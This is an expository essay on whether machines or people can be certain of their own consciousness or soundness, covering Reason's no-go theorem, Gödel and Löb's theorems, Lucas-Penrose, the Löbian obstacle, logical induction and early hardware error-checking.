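Argument A barely depends on computation, and Reason goes on to remove computation from it. She lets P be any physical process, meaning any concrete thing that can change over time, and writes X = O(P), where O is the output of the process. A process in the brain could also go wrong and produce YES when there is no experience. In a wholly physical person, only another physical process could check it, so the regress starts as before. If people are nevertheless certain that they are conscious, their mental processes cannot all supervene on physical ones. By the same argument, a purely physical reader could not be certain that "I am reading this article" is true, or even that "I believe I am reading this article" is.

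Reason draws a conclusion about physics from Argument A. Suppose a woman works through the argument and then asks herself whether she is certainly conscious. If her brain reasons honestly and follows physical law, it should conclude "I cannot be certain", but she answers "yes". Either her thoughts permanently diverge from her brain, or her mind forces her brain to do something it would not have done under physical law alone. Reason thinks that such an intervention must at least violate the conservation of energy, and she labels this violation χ (chi).

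In 2017 Reason suggested looking for it by comparing estimates of the energy produced and consumed in a small region of the brain. Production could be estimated from glucose uptake, for example, and consumption from the magnetic fields of active neurons. Her theory predicts that the two will differ. She notes that measuring the energy that flows between regions is impractical, that effects in different places could cancel out, and that existing imaging methods assume that energy is conserved. She asked for help with an experiment. Even if researchers found a mismatch, an error in one of these indirect measures would be a much more likely explanation than a failure of energy conservation.

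The inference to χ is also weaker than it looks. A magnetic field can bend the path of a moving charged particle without changing the particle's energy, because the force acts at right angles to the motion. So even if a mind did push matter off the course physics predicts, energy would not necessarily appear or disappear.

Reason herself discusses a possible loophole. In the single mind Q interpretation of quantum mechanics, physical states never settle into one outcome, and a purely mental property determines what each observer experiences. Observation might then select brains containing a group of cells whose only function is to force the answer "yes" to "Am I conscious?" No energy would have to go missing, but these brains would not fully carry out the honest reasoning that Argument A assumes.

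### What the later papers change

In *A No-Go Theorem for the Mind–Body Problem*, Reason (2019) identifies two weaknesses in her first paper. She had assumed without justification that the relevant mental processes are functions, which assign an output to each input. She had also assumed that healthy people have self-certainty, which she acknowledges many philosophers and cognitive scientists do not accept. She now separates the argument about machines from the claim about people. Under Theorem A, no physical system that can reason like a human being can be unconditionally certain of the answer to any yes/no question. She says that whether people can be certain that they are conscious is an empirical question.

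Her proof of Theorem A generalises BadP. For any physical process that gives the right answer to a yes/no question, there could be another that gives the opposite answer, because an engineer can always reverse a process by inserting a NOT. If M is in the state that normally stands for YES, it has to find out which kind of process put it there. Reason introduces an Axiom of Fallibility, which states that nobody can be certain whether an arbitrarily chosen physical process performs a given function without finding out something about that process. She compares this to drawing a pebble from a bag of mixed colours, since you cannot tell the pebble's colour without examining it. But examining a process takes another physical process, which could also be reversed.

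She then applies the proof to the cogito. If M asks whether it exists, then it exists, however badly its circuits work. Reason replies that M must first establish that it is asking the question, which takes a further process. She concludes that a physical system with human powers of reasoning could not be certain even of its own existence.

The 2017 and 2019 papers contain almost the same derivation of the regress but draw different conclusions from it. In both, Reason supposes that M is physical and certain of some statement, and derives an endless series of checks. In 2017 she rejects the premise that all mental processes are physical, and in 2019 she rejects the premise that M is certain. The change matters because a contradiction shows that at least one premise is false, but not which one.

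Closer To Truth's *Reason's No-Go Theorem against Materialism/Supervenience* summarises her more recent work. In 2021 she and K. Shah connected the regress with diagonal arguments, the technique Turing used to prove that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. Gödel's theorems about proof use a similar technique. In 2023 Reason restated the proof in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, using a mathematical model meant to cover every physical system capable of observation, prediction and memory. She also narrowed the theorem so that, strictly speaking, it applies to theories of a system and not to the system itself. She concludes that any physicalist theory of a self-aware, intelligent system is internally inconsistent.

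The additional mathematics makes the derivation harder to fault, but it cannot establish the premise that people have self-certainty. Closer To Truth quotes Reason as saying in 2024 that whether to accept the cogito as a basis for self-certainty cannot be settled by purely theoretical argument. By then she presented the result as a conflict between three postulates: that all mental states supervene on objectively observable processes, that people are genuinely self-aware, and that they are rational. At least one must be false, so someone more confident of the first than of the other two can accept the whole proof and remain a physicalist.

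### Does M have to check P first?

Argument A is about certainty, not knowledge. A fallibilist could say that M knows it is conscious even though P might be faulty, just as you can know where you parked even though your memory might be wrong. Reason agrees that only absolute certainty is at issue. A physical system could still be reasonably certain that it is conscious, or certain given some further assumption. She mentions the philosopher David Chalmers's case of an expert mathematician who has reason to think that someone may have given him a drug that destroys mathematical ability. Chalmers suggests that the mathematician could regain his confidence by ignoring this possibility. Reason thinks his certainty would then rest on an assumption, so it would not be absolute.

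The argument does not change how often M is right, and a check can be useful even if nothing guarantees that it is correct. Reason's proof assumes that M can correct itself. She takes M's reasoning to be "sound in principle", meaning that if M makes a mistake, nothing in principle stops M from eventually correcting it. So Theorem A is compatible with a machine that finds and repairs every one of its errors, though the machine could never be certain that it had finished.

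Even about certainty, the argument assumes that nobody can be certain of an answer without being certain that the process behind it works. Many philosophers reject this principle. Externalists require only that the process be reliable enough, not that anyone verify it. Reason reports a similar objection from Chalmers, who suggested that to be certain of a statement, M only has to be certain of that statement, not of an infinite series of others about its own workings.

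Reason replies that she has proved the requirement rather than assumed it. She argues that M can deduce that its process may be fallible, that its answer may therefore be wrong, and that it cannot be certain of the answer unless it can determine that the process is working. But an externalist denies the last step. That step seems proved because of how she defines certainty. In the 2019 paper, M is certain only if it can correctly decide that its evidence rules out every possibility in which the state recording its answer is incorrect. By this definition, M cannot be certain of anything without judging whether its own workings are correct. An internalist may well want this kind of definition, but an externalist has no reason to accept it.

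Chalmers also suggested that M might have different evidence when its process works than when it fails. This is quite persuasive for consciousness, because BadP goes wrong only when E is 0, when there is no experience at all. If M is conscious, it has an experience that would be missing in the case it is supposed to worry about. Reason replies that M would need a process to evaluate this evidence, which would restart the regress. Her reply works if evidence counts only after something has evaluated it, but it will not persuade someone who thinks an experience is a ground for belief simply by being there.

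Some of Reason's readers have suggested that many processes might support one another even if none is reliable alone. Engineers do make machines more reliable by having several components do the same job. Reason replies that the whole group can be treated as one process, which might also be wrong. This reply seems right about certainty.

Reason argues less convincingly in the 2016 paper that an infinite series of checks would need infinite time, or infinite space if the machine ran them all at once. One finite proof can cover infinitely many cases, as a proof about the thermometer's conversion can cover every temperature. Perhaps M could find a general proof that all its checks are accurate. But it would still need some process to find and understand the proof, and that process would be unchecked. M would therefore have to rely on something unchecked however fast it was, even if it were infinitely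 large.

### Does direct acquaintance stop the regress?

Reason concedes that P need not be physical, and that the argument applies to any process whose output determines X. If a person had an immaterial soul that examined itself and reported what it found, the examination might be faulty, and the soul would need to check it. So Reason has to say not only that the mind is not physical, but also that people know they are conscious without any process coming in between.

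She thinks they do, by what philosophers call acquaintance, a direct awareness of one's own experience. In the notation of Argument A, E determines X with no P in between. She adds in a footnote that E must also directly determine that it directly determines X, in a way the person can be certain is reliable. This seems to amount to a check that confirms its own reliability, which Reason said no process could provide. She may be right that experience is special in this respect, but she has not shown how acquaintance meets the condition, and the main evidence that it does is that people seem to be certain.

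The 2017 and 2019 papers try to explain the difference. Reason defines physical processes as objectively real, meaning that their properties do not depend on anybody's awareness of them. There is therefore always a further fact about whether a physical process is working correctly, which M has to check. If the process behind self-certainty were only subjectively real, there would be no such fact to check.

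This may be true of an experience, but self-certainty also involves a judgement, the answer YES to a question. If the judgement is separate from the experience, it can presumably fail to match it, as when someone misjudges how many speckles they see on a hen, and the regress starts again. If the judgement and the experience are the same thing, they cannot fail to match, but a physicalist can say that too.

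Sydney Shoemaker's constitutivism, as Reason describes it, holds that being certain that one is conscious wholly or partly overlaps with the physical basis of consciousness. In the simplest version, the two, X and E, are identical, so M cannot be in the state YES without being conscious, and BadP is impossible. Reason accepts that the answer YES would then be correct. But she objects that M would still have to be certain that X and E are identical, and that it could find this out only through a physical process, to which Argument A applies.

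This reply requires more of M than of people. Hardly anyone who is certain of being conscious has heard of acquaintance, and philosophers disagree about whether it exists. If people can be certain by acquaintance without first establishing that they have it, then M should be able to be certain through an identity without first establishing the identity. If M does have to establish the identity first, then people have to establish first that they are acquainted with their experience, and hardly anyone has done so.

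Reason could answer that M loses its certainty because it can follow Argument A, but her readers can follow it too. In her view, M loses its certainty as soon as it cannot rule out that it is a computer or other physical system. A reader who is undecided about physicalism is in the same position, and by the same reasoning she should stop being certain that she is conscious. The reader might protest that she is obviously conscious and so cannot be a purely physical system. A conscious machine could make the identical protest, and Reason would have to say that the machine was wrong. Neither the reader nor the machine could tell from the protest itself which of them was entitled to make it.

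### Are people certain that they are conscious?

If people are not certain in Reason's sense, Theorem A applies to them as well, and she has found no difference between people and machines. Reason thinks many will find self-certainty intuitively obvious. A person needs to know only that there is some experience, not what consciousness is or whether they are awake. Reason also argues that if people were purely physical, none of them could be certain that they were not dead, in the sense of not existing at all. She knows of no philosopher or cognitive scientist who is prepared to accept that.

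This is odd to accept, but less absurd than it sounds, because people can lack absolute certainty about something without seriously doubting it. Someone who declines a bet with enormous stakes on whether all bachelors are unmarried doesn't seriously doubt that they are. Similarly, a physicalist could say that people know perfectly well that they exist and are conscious, and that their grounds fall short only of a standard that includes a complete check of their own brains.

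Illusionists, such as the philosopher Keith Frankish, hold that consciousness does not have the properties it appears to have. Reason thinks her argument survives this, because a person could still be absolutely certain of having at least the illusion of being conscious. But an illusion may be only a mistaken judgement, which a machine with no experience could also make. If so, being certain of the illusion does not mean being certain of an experience. If the illusion is an experience, then Reason has assumed what illusionists question.

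Reason calls the question empirical, but it is hard to see what observations would settle it. People's statements about themselves can't settle it, because a one-line program can print "I am certainly conscious". Several of Reason's readers pointed this out, and she replied that such a program would not be reasoning as people do, so the theorem would not apply to it. That is fair, but a physicalist can explain human claims to certainty in a similar way. Perhaps people say they are certain, and feel certain, because their brains produce that answer without reasoning through Argument A. Reason considers a milder version of this idea and thinks it would take a remarkable coincidence for a faulty brain to produce the right answer reliably. But a tendency to answer "yes" would nearly always give the right answer in a creature that is usually conscious when asked whether it is, although it would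 not give certainty in her sense.

The energy experiment would be a more independent test, but only if the inference from self-certainty to a violation of energy conservation were sound. For now, Reason's premise about people rests on how certain each person finds herself on reflection. That may be good evidence of psychological certainty, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone meets a standard that requires every process to be checked.

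### Can anyone be certain of Argument A?

According to Theorem A, no physical system that reasons like a human being can be certain of the answer to any yes/no question. "Is Argument A sound?" is a yes/no question, so M cannot be certain that Argument A is sound. M therefore cannot be certain that it can be certain of nothing.

M can doubt its own certainty without contradiction, because one possibility of error that it cannot rule out is enough to make it uncertain. If M follows Argument A and finds it convincing, it has a reason to doubt its own processes even if it is not certain that the argument is correct. But M cannot establish its uncertainty with the certainty that the argument says it lacks. When Reason claims that M can "deduce" its uncertainty, she must therefore mean an ordinary deduction, which might contain a slip. She seems to allow for this in a footnote, where she describes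 intelligent beings as "noisy theorem-provers" that make random errors but not systematic ones.

Human readers face the same regress, even if Reason is right about consciousness. Acquaintance may give a person certainty that she is having an experience, but following a proof takes reasoning and memory, which are processes. Reason concedes that the regress applies to every process, physical or not. So nobody can use Argument A to become certain that human minds are not wholly physical. A reader has to judge how likely it is that every step is valid and every premise is true, including the premise that people are absolutely certain they are conscious. She then has to weigh that likelihood against the evidence that energy is conserved, which is about as strong as any in science.

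## Can a machine prove that its own reasoning is sound?

Reason's argument depends on the possibility that a process inside the machine is faulty. But even a machine whose circuits never fail and which applies its rules exactly could reach false conclusions if its axioms or rules were unsound. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published a theorem which implies that a machine capable of enough arithmetic can prove its own axioms and rules sound only if they are unsound.

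Gödel's theorem is about consistency. A system of axioms and rules is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. A consistent system can still be unsound, just as a witness can tell a consistent story that is false. But every sound system is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true. A machine that cannot prove its own consistency therefore cannot prove its own soundness either. As McCullough (1995) points out in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, it cannot even state its own soundness in full, although it can state its own consistency.

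### Gödel's second theorem

The result that matters here is the second of Gödel's two incompleteness theorems. As Charlesworth (2016) explains in *A Theorem about Computationalism and "Absolute" Truth*, it applies to a formal system S under three conditions:

- S includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers;
- a computer can check whether something is a proof in S;
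- S is consistent.

Under these conditions S cannot prove Con(S), a formula of arithmetic that is true exactly when S is consistent.

Benacerraf (1967) sketches the proof in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turned questions about proofs into questions about numbers. He then constructed a formula H that is true exactly when no number is the code of a proof of H in S. Suppose S proves H. S contains enough arithmetic to check that proof, so S also proves that H has a proof. But this is the negation of H, so S is inconsistent. Therefore, if S is consistent, it does not prove H, and H is true.

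The second theorem comes from repeating this reasoning inside S, which gives a proof in S of "if Con(S), then H". If S also proved Con(S), it would prove H and so be inconsistent.

A system can come close to proving its own consistency. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) mentions that ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, can prove the consistency of each finite set of its own axioms. ZFC has infinitely many axioms, but any single proof uses only finitely many, so any contradiction would follow from one of these finite sets. But if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove the general statement that every finite set of its axioms is consistent.

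One system can also prove the consistency of another. Gerhard Gentzen proved that arithmetic is consistent, but he used methods that go beyond arithmetic. Anyone who doubted arithmetic might doubt those methods too and want them checked, which starts another regress.

### Would a proof have been reassuring?

Even without Gödel's theorem, a machine's proof of its own consistency would not be worth much. In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so an inconsistent machine could also prove that it is consistent. Charlesworth gives the example of someone who asserts both that 91 is prime and that it is not. The first claim implies that either 91 or 4 is prime, and the second rules out 91, so 4 must be prime.

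The same two steps work if we replace "4 is prime" with "this system is consistent", so an inconsistent system proves its own consistency, along with everything else it can express. Finding Con(S) among a machine's theorems is therefore no reason to trust the machine more. If the machine meets the first two conditions, Gödel's theorem implies that a machine that proves Con(S) is inconsistent.

The theorem is a more serious problem for a plan David Hilbert proposed early in the twentieth century. He wanted to prove that the more abstract parts of mathematics are consistent, using only elementary methods that nobody doubted. If S includes those methods, they cannot prove Con(S), because any such proof would also be a proof in S, which the theorem rules out.

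### Löb's theorem

Instead of proving its own consistency, a machine might try to prove only that it is reliable about one statement φ, in the sense that "if I can prove φ, then φ is true". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a system meeting Gödel's first two conditions can prove this only if it can also prove φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* concludes that a proof system cannot trust itself about a statement unless it already has the answer. For example, a system can prove "if I can prove Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it can prove the conjecture.

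The theorem is easiest to follow with a false statement. Write □φ for "S can prove φ", and suppose that S proves

□(0 = 1) → 0 = 1.

This looks harmless, since it says only that S will not mislead us about one absurd equation. But Gödel's coding method also provides a sentence L that is equivalent in S to "□L → 0 = 1". The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that S can prove L. Then it can prove □L → 0 = 1, which is equivalent to L. It can also prove □L, by checking its proof of L. Putting these together, it can prove 0 = 1.
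2. S can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so it proves □L → □(0 = 1).
3. S also proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, by assumption. So it proves □L → 0 = 1.
4. But this is equivalent to L, so S proves L.
5. By checking that proof, S proves □L.
6. From steps 3 and 5, S proves 0 = 1.

More simply, S already proves that 0 is not 1, so the assumption amounts to saying that S cannot prove 0 = 1. This is the claim that S is consistent, which S can prove only if it is inconsistent.

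Formal models of knowledge have the same problem. They usually include the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, which has the form □φ → φ when □ means "the agent knows". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they include sentences like L, in which an agent reasons about its own knowledge or beliefs. It proposes two weaker logics that avoid the contradiction.

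### Lucas and Penrose

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's work shows that the mind is not a machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets out his reasoning. For any consistent machine that proves theorems of arithmetic, there is a true formula H that the machine cannot prove. A person who follows Gödel's argument can see that H is true, so the person can do something the machine cannot. Adding H to the machine's axioms does not help, because the result is a different machine, with a different H that it cannot prove.

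The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994. In one version, as McCullough reconstructs it, we suppose that a system F proves exactly the mathematical statements that Penrose finds unassailably true, and that Penrose knows this. He would have to regard F as sound, because it would be unreasonable to doubt the basis of his own unassailable beliefs. He would then be equally sure that F's Gödel sentence is true. But F does not prove that sentence, so F does not capture all of his reasoning. Penrose concluded that human mathematical understanding is not computable, and he looked to quantum physics for an explanation.

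Both arguments need more than Gödel proved. His reasoning shows only that H is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that H is true, a person also has to know that the system is consistent. If the system is supposed to describe her own mind, she has to know that she is consistent herself.

Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas in conversation before Lucas published his paper. If people are formal systems of the kind Gödel described, they cannot prove their own consistency either. They might also be inconsistent. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem until Percy Heawood found a flaw in 1890. Charlesworth also quotes the logician Martin Davis, who lists Frege, Curry, Church, Quine and Rosser as great logicians who proposed systems that turned out to be inconsistent.

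Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", which people give up when they notice them. He argued that an inconsistent machine would assert anything, whereas people do not believe that they live on Mars. But a person's beliefs might contain a contradiction so hard to notice that she never draws any conclusion from it. Lucas also suggested that we have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all. Perhaps we do, but that would not make the assumption true. And if people count as consistent despite mistakes they would correct, it is hard to see why a machine that corrects its mistakes should not count as consistent too.

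### Could a person be a machine without knowing which one?

Benacerraf imagines a machine called Maud that cannot prove H from its axioms. Lucas cannot prove H from those axioms either, but he can convince himself informally that H is true, and nothing in Gödel's theorems prevents Maud from doing the same. If a machine cannot convince itself of anything, that is already a difference between minds and machines, and Gödel's theorems add nothing to it.

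Benacerraf then tries to make the best case for Lucas. Assuming that whatever a person can prove is true, he derives a contradiction from three claims about her and some machine W:

- she can prove that W is adequate for arithmetic;
- she can prove that she can prove everything W can;
- W can prove everything she can.

Strictly, the last two claims concern everything that follows logically from what she could prove. Lucas would reject the third claim, but the contradiction shows only that at least one of the three is false. A person might be a machine and be unable to find out which one. Constructing the machine's Gödel sentence requires its program, so watching its output would not be enough. Benacerraf remarks that if he is a machine, he cannot obey Socrates' instruction to know himself. In an appendix he admits that one of his own assumptions, that everything he can prove is true, seems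 to lead to a contradiction by itself once he treats it as something he has proved. One would expect this from Löb's theorem.

In 1995 Putnam gave a more practical reply to Penrose, which Buechner (2020) describes in *Using Kreisel's Way Out to Refute Lucas-Penrose-Putnam Anti-Functionalist Arguments*. The program that describes human reasoning might be too long for anybody to read in a lifetime, in which case nobody could see that it was consistent, even if it was. Lucas answered this kind of worry by saying that other mathematicians and computers could help. They might well help with the length, but anyone checking the program this way would be relying on their reasoning as well as her own.

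McCullough argues that the limit is not specific to computers. He describes a woman with probes in her brain that read her beliefs. A "yes" light flashes if she believes that the answer to a question is yes, and a "no" light flashes if she believes that it is no. The experimenter asks, "Will the 'no' light flash?" If she believes that it will, the "yes" light flashes and she is wrong. If she believes that it won't, the "no" light flashes and she is wrong again. She can avoid error only by forming no belief, in which case neither light flashes and the correct answer is no. But if she is convinced that all her beliefs are sound, she can work out that the answer is no, and believing this makes the "no" light flash, so she is wrong.

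Thinking harder will not help her, so the problem is not a lack of intelligence. Another person could easily give the right answer, and so could a computer. Lucas similarly looks at a machine's Gödel sentence from outside, so his advantage, if he has one, comes from not being that machine.

Having a mind that no computer could simulate would not help either. McCullough considers a system containing the axioms of set theory and every true statement of arithmetic. No computer could list its theorems, but the system still cannot prove its own consistency, because its theorems can be defined within it. He concludes that if human reasoning is computable, then either it is unsound or people cannot know both what their reasoning powers are and that those powers are sound.

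### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel was more cautious than Lucas. In his 1951 Gibbs lecture, he argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are "absolutely unsolvable" problems about whole-number solutions to polynomial equations. A problem is absolutely unsolvable if no proof that humans could conceive would settle it.

He reasoned that nobody can consistently say of a definite list of axioms and rules, "I am certain that these are all correct, and they contain all of mathematics." Anyone certain that the axioms and rules are correct would be equally certain that they are consistent, but their consistency is a mathematical fact that cannot be proved from them. According to Solomon Feferman, whom Charlesworth quotes, Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine but apparently did not think he had a conclusive proof. Even the either/or assumes that human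 mathematical reasoning is consistent, though Charlesworth offers a related theorem about agents in general that avoids such assumptions.

### Turing on infallibility

Alan Turing had already suggested a way to live with these theorems in 1947, when he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that several theorems show almost exactly that, but they do not show how intelligent a machine might be if it is not expected to be infallible.

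This works because Gödel's theorem requires consistency without exception. A machine that makes informed guesses and is sometimes wrong does not meet that condition, so it can assert its own Gödel sentence, or its own general reliability, and may well be right. Its assertions no longer guarantee anything, but neither do those of mathematicians, whom Lucas and Penrose compared with a machine that never makes mistakes.

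Every statement follows from a contradiction, but this would ruin a fallible machine only if it kept both contradictory statements and went on drawing conclusions from them. Charlesworth notes that we would not normally call a colleague inconsistent just because he once said that 91 is prime and then that it is not. A machine can withdraw one of the two statements, as the colleague presumably did.

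### Evidence short of proof

A machine that cannot prove its own consistency might still have good evidence for it. Buechner develops this idea from a suggestion that the logician Georg Kreisel made in 1972. Gödel's theorem rules out the kind of proof that would give mathematical certainty, but it leaves open whether other evidence could support consistency to a lesser degree.

The most obvious evidence that arithmetic is consistent is that mathematicians have used it for a very long time without finding a contradiction. Kreisel was unimpressed by this sort of evidence, partly because nobody knew which statistical principles would let it support the whole system and not just the part that people have tried. He also thought that mathematicians trust a system mainly because they have reflected on what its symbols mean. Buechner points out that if machines can use either kind of evidence, supporting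 consistency this way does not distinguish them from people.

### Trusting a successor

The difference between proof and weaker evidence matters when a machine has to rely on reasoning it has not yet seen. An agent that controls the valves in a chemical plant, for example, might open a valve only after proving that this is safe. Before it hands control to a faster machine with the same axioms and rules, it needs to prove that whatever the new machine proves safe really is safe, because it cannot check the new machine's proofs in advance.

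For valve 7, this means proving "if the successor can prove that opening valve 7 is safe, then it is safe". Both machines can prove exactly the same things, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove this sentence only if it can already prove that opening valve 7 is safe. The same goes for every other valve, including any that would release poisonous gas. An agent with sound axioms cannot prove that opening such a valve is safe, so it can never prove the general assurance. If it insists on that proof, it will never hand over to its successor.

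Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty, the Löbian obstacle, in 2013. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises their result as showing that an agent can prove its successor's logic consistent only if that logic is weaker than its own. The logic must then weaken with each successor, which is the opposite of what one would want from a series of improving machines.

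An agent that rewrites its own code faces a similar problem. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), it cannot even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it used before the change. The paper proposes adding a separate notion of what an agent may assert to get around this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) finds no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time, so an agent that only keeps learning also has some version of the problem.

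All this applies to agents that act only on proof, but *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* observed that AI's recent successes had come from statistical learning. People don't wait for proof either. A night-shift engineer hands the plant over to a colleague because she has good reason to think him competent. It would be useful to have a mathematical account of how a machine could trust later reasoning in this way.

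### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) provides such an account for a reasoner's trust in its own later beliefs. The reasoner is slowly given proved theorems, for example those of Peano arithmetic. Each day it assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including ones that nobody has proved yet. As in de Finetti's account of belief, it treats each probability as a fair price, at which it will buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true.

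Programs called traders bet against these prices. Each trader must be efficient, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

This requirement has many consequences, one of which is that a logical inductor's prices must converge. If the price of a ticket kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60. It would make unlimited profits without ever owning more than one ticket or knowing what the statement on the ticket meant.

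Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the requirement. It combines the traders, each with a limited budget, into one large trader. Every day it searches for prices that limit the large trader's gain. The limit is half a dollar on the first day, a quarter on the second, and so on, so the total gain never reaches a dollar.

The guarantee about self-trust is, very roughly,

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*.

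The left-hand side is the probability that the inductor gives φ now, on the supposition that it will later give φ a probability above *p*. The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks towards zero". Suppose the inductor currently gives φ a probability of only 20 per cent. On the supposition that it will later give φ more than 95 per cent, its current probability for φ rises to about 95 per cent or higher. The inductor defers to its later probability without having seen the reasons for it. This trust is justified in the sense that it follows from the betting requirement, so a reasoner that persistently violated it would let some trader make unlimited profits.

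The inductor avoids the trap in McCullough's experiment because it can give an answer between yes and no. Consider the sentence "on day *n*, the price of this sentence will be below 50 cents". Traders would buy if the price were clearly below 50 cents, because the sentence would be true, and sell if it were clearly above, because the sentence would be false. The price ends up so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

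Such sentences also show why the guarantee is only rough. Suppose a similar sentence refers to a later price, and that price will be exactly 50 cents. The sentence will then be false, so the inductor should give it a probability near zero now rather than adopt its later estimate. The exact theorem therefore replaces the sharp cut-off at *p* with a gradual one.

An inductor's confidence in consistency is similarly qualified. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, the inductor becomes nearly certain by day *n* that no proof of a contradiction has length *f*(*n*) or less. But its probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent, with no limit on proof length, settles strictly between 0 and 1 and need not be high, because the axioms prove neither that statement nor its negation. The inductor therefore has the statistical principles that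 Kreisel found missing, but they still do not support the system as a whole.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorems describe what happens in the long run, and there is no general way to calculate how long that is. Suppose that, for any statement and any price below a dollar, we could compute a day by which the statement's price must be above that level if the statement is provable. The price of an unprovable statement never approaches a dollar, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. We could then determine whether any given statement was provable, which Turing's work on the halting problem shows is impossible. A user looking at a price on a particular day therefore cannot tell in general how far to rely on it.

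The algorithm is also far too slow to run in practice, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not intended for practical use. An inductor does not decide what to think about or how to act, so it could not run the chemical plant. But logical induction does show that a system can trust its later reasoning without the kind of proof that Löb's theorem rules out. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a method for estimating quantities from arguments short of proof might also be able to trust itself, but nobody yet understands such a method well enough to investigate this properly.

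Like a proof of correctness, the guarantee does not protect against false premises or hardware faults. If an inductor's axioms are consistent but include a false statement about the world, the inductor will come to believe that statement and expect to keep believing it.

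## How reliable can a machine become without being certain?

Early computers made hardware errors so often that programmers had to plan for them. Turing (1951), in *Programmers' Handbook (1st Edition) for the Manchester Electronic Computer Mark II*, called intermittent faults, which come and go without lasting damage, one of the machine's most serious problems and "certainly the most exasperating". His remedies make an undetected error unlikely but don't rule it out, because each check would itself need checking.

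Some checks were simple. Users ran a series of test routines every day and could declare the machine serviceable if each one ran for about five minutes without an error. A program that had computed both the sine and the cosine of an angle could add their squares, which should come to 1, and stop if the total was too far off.

Turing also advised programmers to repeat calculations, but in short pieces. Suppose a calculation is so long that the machine has a 90 per cent chance of making a mistake. Running it twice and comparing the answers is nearly useless, because both runs will be free of errors only one time in a hundred. Turing suggested dividing the work into parts with a chance of error below about 0.2 and doing each part twice. Matching answers are then fairly strong evidence that both are right, since two random faults will rarely produce the same wrong number.

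When this was impracticable, he recommended working in "bursts", with the machine's working space divided into three equal areas, A, B and C:

1. Copy the data in A into B and C.
2. Carry out the burst in A, then swap A and B, so that B holds the result and A holds the original data again.
3. Carry out the burst in A a second time and compare the result with B. If they agree, go on to the next burst.
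4. If they disagree, copy C back into A and try a third time. If the new result matches B, go on. Otherwise restore the original data and start the burst again.

Suppose a calculation takes ten bursts, each with a 0.2 chance of error. A single unchecked run would complete all ten correctly about 11 per cent of the time. Turing's procedure nearly always completes them correctly, but it carries out about 31 bursts on average. It also leaves only a third of the working space for the calculation, which Turing admitted would rule it out for many jobs.

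The procedure doesn't check the comparison in steps 3 and 4. But comparing two results usually takes much less time than computing them, so an intermittent fault is much less likely to occur during the comparison.

Repetition does not help with program errors, because a faulty program gives the same wrong answer every time. Turing described an example from an earlier machine on which multiplication was slow, where a programmer had used a shortcut that failed when a certain quantity was below 2⁻¹⁰, or about a thousandth. A test with random numbers had only about one chance in a thousand of exposing the mistake. Somebody found it because the quantity happened to be zero in a case they examined.

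### Three copies and a vote

In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann explained why computers need very reliable parts. In a microphone or a radar set, a mistake usually matters only in proportion to its share of all the steps, but in a computer a single wrong step can spoil the whole result. He estimated that a typical problem might take 10¹² operations, so the chance of error in each had to be well below 10⁻¹². Telephone engineers considered a relay excellent if it failed once in 10⁹ operations, a rate that would cause about a thousand failures in one such problem.

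In lectures four years later, von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how engineers could get reliable results from parts like these. His basic idea was to give the same input to several identical machines and accept the answer that most of them produce. Suppose there are three copies, and each gives a wrong yes-or-no answer with probability *p*. The vote goes wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or if all three are, which has probability *p*³. The total is

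3*p*² − 2*p*³.

For *p* = 0.01 this comes to 0.000298, so the three copies together are wrong about 34 times less often than one copy.

The component that counts the votes can fail too. If it gives the wrong output with probability ε, the chance that the final answer is wrong becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3*p*² − 2*p*³).

With *p* = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the probability of error is about 0.0013, mostly from the voter. If the voter is as unreliable as the copies, the probability is 0.0103, slightly worse than with a single copy. Adding a second voter to check the first doesn't solve the problem, because the second voter then produces the final output. As von Neumann pointed out, a machine of this kind cannot be more reliable than its last component. Voting therefore helps most when the voter is much simpler than the copies, as it usually is.

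In a long calculation, small errors accumulate unless something corrects them. Suppose a memory cell has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping in each cycle. After a thousand cycles, the chance that it holds the right value is only about 57 per cent, and this eventually falls to almost 50 per cent. Repeated rounds of voting can prevent this if ε is below 1/6. The error rate then settles at roughly ε + 3ε² for small ε. If ε is 1/6 or more, the answers become random even with voting.

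These figures assume that every voter receives copies of the same signal, which is hard to arrange throughout a circuit. Von Neumann gave a construction that works for a wide class of circuits, but it requires ε to be below 0.0073 and roughly triples the number of components for each step in the longest chain. A circuit whose longest chain has ten steps would need nearly 60,000 times as many components, and he called the procedure impractical.

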